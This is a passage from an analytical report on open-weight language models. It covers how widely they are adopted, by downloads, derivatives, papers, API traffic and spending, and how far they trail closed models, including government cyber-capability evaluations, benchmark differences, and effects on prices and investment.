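Other events happened in the same weeks. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and the study took its language-model projects from a broader list of generative AI projects. DeepSeek published its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls. Either release could have led people to copy AI projects even if American policy had not changed. Comparing AI projects with other software removes the effect of a general rise in GitHub activity, but not the effect of a rise in interest in AI.

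Developers may also fork a project and never use it. Even a reliable rise in forks would show what developers did with open projects, but not why companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek published their weights.

Jin and colleagues found another sign of adaptation in research papers. After October 2022, Chinese researchers' output grew relative to American researchers' in subjects such as compressing models and running them with less memory. But they measured the difference in the number of contributions, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general, so the difference could have risen even if Chinese researchers devoted the same share of their work to these subjects as before.

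Export controls may have strengthened the case for publishing weights in China. A company short of chips has good reason to let others host its models, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made to comply with the first American limits. But Chinese policy favoured open source years before the controls, and Chinese companies had the same commercial reasons to publish as American ones.

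## Who builds and who uses open models

In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives of leading open language models were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% two years earlier, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

Nobody has a complete count of who uses open models, because developers can't see what happens to weights after someone downloads them. Researchers rely instead on partial records: downloads, derivatives, scientific papers, traffic through hosting services, surveys and company spending. These suggest very different levels of use, mostly because they measure different things.

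### Downloads from Hugging Face

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads.

Automated downloads distort even this careful count. The tests for vLLM, for example, regularly download a small 2022 Meta model that hardly anyone uses. For many comparisons, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, which also excludes downloads by people who deliberately keep using an older model.

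Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads, mostly of small models for classifying or searching text and images. Stable Diffusion then brought in thousands of hobbyists, who published their own versions and adapters. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

In these shares, each download counts toward whoever uploaded the model. If a volunteer uploads a compressed copy of Qwen, its downloads count toward the volunteer, although Alibaba did nearly all the training. The fall in companies' share therefore doesn't mean that individuals have taken over training base models.

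Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of recent models and American developers had 15.8%, which put China ahead for the first time. But individual users and international online groups, which the data doesn't assign to a country, had 57.6%. One of these groups, lmstudio-community, republishes other developers' models for home computers and alone had 16.4%. Crediting each copy to the developer of its base model could easily widen or reverse China's 1.3-point lead.

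Downloads are also concentrated in a small share of models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own figures, reported that 1.5% of the 2.96 million public model repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues attributed 49.6% of downloads to a sample of 2,875 models, made up of the top 200 from each week. Hugging Face (2026), writing before the AI Wire analysis, attributed that share to just 200 models, apparently by misreading Longpre and colleagues.

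None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps software search text, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. That is about 70% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for all models in five years. A raw count includes every repeated request, so it can be far higher than the number of people using a model.

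### The shift from American to Chinese base models

Lambert and Brand left out such search and classification models and tracked about 1,500 language models from the main developers. Their cumulative counts start in November 2023.

| Developers' region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
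| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China passed the United States in late July 2025, and by March 2026 its lead had grown to 428 million downloads.

The direction of this change is more certain than its size. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are easy to load repeatedly. Up to July 2025 they removed unusual spikes from the daily figures, but from August they added unfiltered counts. This switch came just as China took the lead, so it may have exaggerated the growth afterwards, though it would have raised the American figures too.

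Derivatives are a better sign of active use because making them takes work. Lambert and Brand excluded those with five or fewer downloads and those that only convert a model to run on home computers. China's share of the remaining new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69%, leaving about 1% for all other Chinese developers combined.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

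index = sum of the squares of all suppliers' shares

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares, ten equal suppliers score 0.1 and a monopoly scores 1. Qwen's 69% share of derivatives contributes 0.48 by itself. American competition authorities reviewing mergers consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Derivatives are not sales, but by this measure the supply of base models is very concentrated.

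Alibaba gained this lead by frequently releasing models in many sizes, most of them under a permissive licence. In February 2026, six of its small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek leads only among models with more than 250 billion parameters, which few people can afford to fine-tune.

American models can still attract many users. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand use this ratio:

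relative adoption = a model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-highest count among similar-sized models after t days

OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored about 20 after 180 days. Even so, The AI Wire reported that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were based on Chinese models.

### Models used in scientific papers

Scientific papers show what people did with a model after downloading it. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

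Dunivin analyzed papers that use a single model family separately, because papers that compare several families tend to include the well-known ones regardless of their authors' preferences. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%, half of the open-weight total. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%.

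Much of Qwen's share comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for date and subject, Dunivin estimated that papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Papers with no visible link to China had a 9.2% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model and an 18.5% chance of using one from another country. Researchers at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than other researchers to use non-Chinese open models, so they don't seem to prefer open models in general.

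The exact size of this difference is uncertain, because Dunivin could find the authors' institutions for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Dunivin also classified whole model families as open or closed, so a paper that used one of Alibaba's closed Qwen models would count as using an open model. Because papers take months to write and publish, the data lag behind researchers' choices.

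### Traffic through OpenRouter and Vercel

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many different models, so it can record which ones they actually use. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek also replaced Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the model developer with the most requests.

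This does not mean that open models have 80% of the market. A top-ten list leaves out traffic to other models, and OpenRouter is small. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that it handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because its purpose is to make switching easy. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

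Even these users relied mostly on closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of the revenue, and cost six times as much as open models on average, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

Vercel, a web-hosting company with a similar service, publishes both volume and spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows how far apart they can be:

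| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token as other models, so developers can send them a lot of routine work for little money. Nearly all the growth in open models' share of spending came from Moonshot and Zhipu, whose newest models handle longer tasks and cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

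Vercel counts open models only from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, which understates the use of open models by leaving out Qwen, gpt-oss and Llama. It also calculates spending from list prices, without accounting for discounts.

Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that open models' share of Vercel's tokens had reached 62% by 22 August. But tokens measure the amount of text, and a few customers with long automated tasks can produce a lot of it. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* also count how many teams use each model, and by that count, five of the six most widely used models in the three months to mid-November were versions of Claude or GPT.

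### Surveys and business spending

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of those who used open models, 51% had them in production, meaning in a product or system in regular use, compared with 63% for closed models.

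The two sets of percentages have different bases. Multiplying them shows that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one. But the survey counts a developer with one small text classifier the same as one whose application sends millions of requests to Claude, and it leaves out people who use AI only through a chatbot or a coding assistant.

Closed models reach production more often in large companies than in small ones (73% against 54%), while open models do so only slightly more often (57% against 53%). SlashData concludes that the main obstacle for open models is the work of deploying and maintaining them, which a hosted service does for its customers. It discounts money and expertise as the main obstacle because large companies have more of both. In Mozilla's figures, 24% of developers named maintenance as a challenge of open models and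 23% named deployment or scaling. Large companies may also favor closed models because they already have contracts with the suppliers, which offer the security certifications that big customers ask for.

Closed models have a much larger lead in business spending. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on language models had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025 and that businesses used closed models for 87% of their language-model work, according to the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Aigazine reported that open models' share fell from 19% to 11% over 2025. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result.

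More recent data comes from Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see what its customers buy. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI used a platform for running open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, saw no sign yet that open models had reduced spending on either company.

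Payment records miss companies that run open models on their own machines, and they don't show which model is inside a product. Thomson Reuters used to review documents with Claude and now uses a model it developed from Qwen. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, built a model on Kimi K3, so a law firm that pays Harvey may be using an open model even though its accounts show no payment for one. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that $19 billion of the $37 billion companies spent on generative AI in 2025 went to applications. Some of those applications presumably run on open models.

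### Few suppliers and many adapters

By August 2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, and people were adding another 180 to 210 a day, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba made very few of these itself. Of the 28,531 versions in the format that llama.cpp uses, only 54 came from its Qwen team. Many people and companies therefore adapt open models, but most depend on a handful of suppliers for the original models.

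### When a supplier stops publishing

If a supplier stops publishing weights, existing derivatives keep working, but their makers no longer receive better base models. To switch to a competitor's model, they have to fine-tune again, because an adapter fits only the weights it was made for. This is fairly easy for someone who kept the training examples and tests, but someone who downloaded another person's adapter may have neither.

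Outsiders would also struggle to continue the original series of models, because the training data is often unavailable. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% by 2025.

Meta's Llama is the closest example so far. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, published few language models over the following year, and kept its next main model closed. Llama's use declined at very different speeds depending on the measure:

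| Measure of Llama's use | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of open models' tokens on OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |
| Share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Share of single-family scientific papers | 12.0% (2025) | 8.6% (first half of 2026) |
| Cumulative downloads | 324 million (September 2025) | 476 million (March 2026) |

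People who use Llama through OpenRouter can switch models by changing a setting, so they left within months. The 0% figure for Llama is slightly misleading, because the data covers only the ten most-used open models each month, and some people probably still used Llama. Developers who fine-tune models switched more slowly. Llama downloads kept rising because many existing programs still load it.

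Llama had lost much of its share of new derivatives before Meta stopped publishing open models. Its share peaked in August 2024, the month before Alibaba released the popular Qwen2.5. Mistral also lost users, even though it kept publishing. It had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but by February 2026 models from all of Europe made up 4%. In both cases, competitors' models became more attractive. A supplier that stops publishing would probably lose developers in the same way, as its last open model becomes outdated.

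Those developers do not necessarily move to another open model. Qwen gained on Hugging Face as Llama declined, but in Menlo's figures, open models' share of business use fell. Aigazine links that fall to the lack of a major Llama update. If that is right, some companies replaced Llama with a closed model, but the figures don't follow individual companies, so this is only a plausible reading.

If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, developers who want a very large model would have several alternatives. According to the investor Tunguz, the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later to models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. Small models would be harder to replace, because Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. People who fine-tune models on their own computers would be left mainly with Google's Gemma,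 OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model and whatever Meta continues to release.

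## How far open models trail closed ones

Developers who choose an open-weight model usually get a less capable one than the closed models they could pay to use. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed models on sale. The estimates vary partly because open models are further behind on some tasks than others, and partly because researchers measure the gap differently.

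### Calculating the lag

To find the lag, a researcher takes an open model's score on a test, looks up when a closed model first scored as high, and subtracts one date from the other:

lag = release date of the open model − date a closed model first reached its score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

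The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had reached 93 days. The average lag over many days is therefore longer than the lag on release days, even when both come from the same scores.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka gives Kimi K3 a lag of 95 days, counting to 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights. Counting to 16 July, when Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service, gives 84 days.

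### Months and points

Researchers also report the gap in points, which is the best closed score minus the best open score on the same day. This gap can widen suddenly when a new closed model is released. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On 20 April 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index, 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, although the lag in time had grown by only three days.

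The top ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A four-month lag now equals nearly twice as many points as it did in 2023, so open developers can fall further behind in points even if they take no longer than before to reach a given score.

### Why general estimates differ

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points. The extra month is weak evidence that the lag was growing, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

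For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up. A stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score, raises the lag for early 2026 from four months to six.

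The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the gap at about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI combined tests of programming, science, mathematics and other subjects on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points.

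Mozilla found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on trends it fitted to results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours.

The same fit implies that the lag is shrinking. Open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models advance as far in a year as closed models do in about 17 months, so the lag would disappear within a year. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and a small change in either doubling time would change that forecast a lot, so the fit is better evidence of how large the lag is than of whether it is shrinking.

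### The lag in cybersecurity

Governments track the lag in cybersecurity abilities separately because it gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in this area by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The difference between the tests was larger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it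 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it considers the evidence for the longer lag weaker.

CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but much stronger closed models already existed. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models can build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57%.

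Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. But on ExploitBench it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. Scores that give partial credit for earlier steps can understate the gap between two models for an attacker who needs to complete the last step.

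Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171.

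Epoch AI's estimate looks longer than AISI's because it counts back from October, although Zhipu had published the weights in August. Counting back from August gives roughly four to six months, about the same as AISI found for GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. The open model GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but did worse than Western models on other security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled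 tests, researchers say* (2026).

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months earlier. They point out that both models can build complete attacks without help. Epoch AI's index still puts Mythos Preview five points ahead, so the two models are not equally good at it.

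### Public and private tests

Developers may train a model on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or not, or on many similar tasks. In the first half of 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months across nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months across eight private benchmarks. These figures come from choosing a series of scores on each benchmark, such as every 5%, and timing how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model had.

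CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the difference. In PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, a model rewrites a program in another language, and hidden tests check the result.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
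| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Preparation does not explain the whole difference. The mathematics and science tests are too easy to separate these models, regardless of whether the models have seen the questions. Private tests also tend to cover different skills, such as solving unusual reasoning problems, and open models may be worse at those. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through independent hosts instead of the developer's service, and mistakes in a host's set-up can lower the score. Some developers of closed models have also had access to supposedly private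 questions, which would make their models look better and the lag seem longer.

### Prices, tokens and test conditions

Most comparisons leave out what a model costs to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the average cost was $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus. For routine work that both models can do, someone on a fixed budget may therefore get more done with the open one.

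Repeated attempts can also make up for some of a model's weakness, and about 70 network runs with V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell which attempt worked, so they are of little use when a model gets stuck at the same step each time.

Testers must limit how many tokens a model may use, and the limit affects the result. In AISI's network test, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. With a much lower limit, the two models would have looked equal.

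Smaller choices in testing also affect the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. The model's ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one with AISI. When a month of progress adds only about two points on an index, differences like these can change an estimate of the lag by weeks.

### Abilities that benchmarks miss

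Mozilla found that open models matched or beat closed ones at designing websites but trailed them in professional work. On GDPval-AA, which tests tasks from skilled occupations, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Open models also had trouble with very long documents. In a test that hid several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

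Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, including designing graphics, building data tools and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, but developers could not practise on them because Epoch AI did not publish them in advance.

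People who use both open and closed models may prefer the one with the lower score. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on a set of agent benchmarks they put together. They attributed their preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

The lag can be longer for people who run models on a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

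### Finished models that the public cannot use

Outsiders can usually compare only published models. A closed developer may spend months testing and preparing a model before its release, or decide not to release it at all. Open developers also finish their models some time before they publish them. The lag between finished models is therefore:

lag between finished models = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

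Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May. An open developer finishes an equally good model in August and publishes it in September. The releases are four months apart, but the open developer reached that level seven months after the closed one.

Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026. Raschka found that it came out 175 days after Claude Fable 5, the first public closed model to reach its score. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If so, Ergo came out 289 days, or about nine and a half months, after Anthropic had a model at that level. Measured from the end of training for both models, the lag would be shorter by however long Amazon waited to release Ergo.

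Cloutier and colleagues point out that delays between training and release are not new, since GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. If closed developers always waited equally long, figures based on public releases would understate how far open models lag but still show correctly whether the lag was growing or shrinking. The trend becomes misleading when the delay changes. If closed developers started keeping their best models for internal use, open models could catch up with every closed model on sale while falling further behind the unreleased ones.

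### The trend since DeepSeek R1

Since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, the public lag has gone up and down, with no reliable sign of convergence or divergence. Raschka gives these figures for several prominent releases, all on the same index:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Closed model reached its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
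| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

The lag roughly halved from R1 to K3.1 Pro, but this does not establish convergence, because Llama 3.1 came out before R1 and had a lag almost as short as K3.1 Pro's. The table also has no entries between January 2025 and July 2026, and a few successful releases are weak evidence about the months between them. Ergo's longer lag does not mean that open models as a whole fell back in December, because K3.1 Pro was still ahead of it.

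Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the agent era, which they date from late 2025, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

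Their result depends heavily on the choice of tests. On their benchmarks, the original R1 was 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and only its May 2025 update closed the gap, giving a lag of 8.5 months. On Raschka's index, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. If the reasoning-era lag was 4.3 months, catching up took no less time in the era of agents. Three eras are also few data points for establishing a trend.

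Some evidence also suggests that the gap is widening. In the threshold comparison of public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew on both kinds of test. Epoch AI's average lag also rose from three months to four. However, Mozilla's growth rates suggest that the gap is narrowing, and all of these results predate K3.1 Pro, which had one of the shortest lags on record. In cybersecurity, AISI's lag figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and Epoch AI's October estimate is consistent with little change since then.

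Even if open models trail by a steady number of months, the score they must reach to catch up keeps rising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the top ECI score was 169 in October 2026 and that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174 by 11 November. The best open model would have had to gain five points in a few weeks to keep the gap in scores from widening.

Short trends have already misled forecasters. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword extended a trend line through the lags on one index and projected that they would reach zero on 3 December. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), it added that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture, and it repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

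## Competition, research and concentration of power

Supporters of open-weight models argue mainly that publishing even the most capable ones can lower prices, let outsiders study how models work, stop a few organisations from controlling the technology, and let users keep using a model whatever its supplier does. Some of these benefits require an open model as good as the best closed one, but others need only a model that is several months behind.

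### Lower prices

Any company with the hardware can host an open model, so hosts have to compete on price. Developers of closed models have to convince customers that their models are worth paying more for. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, and that some open models had more than twenty hosts.

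In 2026 closed developers cut their own prices, but not for their strongest models. These are prices per million output tokens:

| Model | Summer 2026 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna, a small model | $6 at launch, then $1.20 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI's Sol | $30 | $10 |
| Anthropic's Opus | $25 | $20 |
| OpenAI's strongest public model | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $50 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic's strongest public model | $50 (Fable 5) | $50 (Fable 5.1) |

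Open models probably contributed to the cuts. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the July cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes both that cut and Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 to Chinese competition. The September prices come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026), which also names pressure from Chinese open models as a cause.

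But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that they launched cheaper models within hours of each other in September. The clearest break in token prices, which Du (2026) dates to May 2024 in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, is just as hard to attribute. DeepSeek released its cheap V2 model that month, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, a closed model that cost a sixth as much as the original GPT-4.

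*How should AI be priced?*, a theoretical paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts the split between cheaper mid-range models and expensive flagships. Customers who gain little from AI choose the cheap open model, and those who gain most stay with the premium one. The closed developer therefore cuts its mid-range prices to keep the customers in between. Du also found that prices fell quickly among cheap models and showed no steady trend among expensive ones. This is partly because Du sorted the models by price. A strong model that becomes cheap leaves the expensive group, so its price fall barely shows there.

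Closed developers may have to lower their prices even if few customers leave because, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a good open model makes the threat of leaving believable. This pressure has limits, however. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Nagle and Yue's estimate that customers could save about $25 billion a year by using open models more. Customers who give up such savings are probably paying for reliability or a contract with an accountable supplier, or avoiding the work of switching.

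Most of the price benefit so far has come from open models behind the frontier. When Kimi K3 came close to the frontier, Moonshot charged nearly frontier prices. Taboga reports that running a full set of benchmark tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and $712 with the older open model GLM-5.2. Open models at the frontier could eventually lower flagship prices too, but that might leave developers with less money to invest.

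### Investment and the speed of AI development

The day after Moonshot launched K3, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Ball had advised the White House on AI and now leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures. He thinks a developer has less reason to pay for an expensive new model if a free one will soon match it. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball later distinguished between spreading existing AI, which he thinks open models do about as quickly as closed ones, and developing better AI, which he thinks they slow.

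Ball had written in June that developers recover the cost of a model in the few months after its release, before competition reduces their margins, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. A simple example shows why a few months could matter. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and sells for a year. It earns $500 million a month after running costs until a free model matches it, and $100 million a month after that:

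earnings in millions = 500 × months of lead + 100 × (12 − months of lead)

In this hypothetical example, the model earns $3.6 billion and makes a profit if its lead lasts six months, but earns $2.4 billion and makes a loss if the lead lasts three. A closed competitor could end the lead just as early. Open models therefore reduce investment only if they catch up sooner than closed competitors would, or force prices lower.

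Ball's employer would benefit if open models were less popular. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. His employer's interest is a reason to examine the claim carefully, but not to reject it.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, raises two economic objections to Ball's argument. The first is that free software does not always discourage investment. Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from the products they built around it. The second is that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are valuable and that open models will remove the reason to build them, because developers can keep investing if customers keep paying for frontier models.

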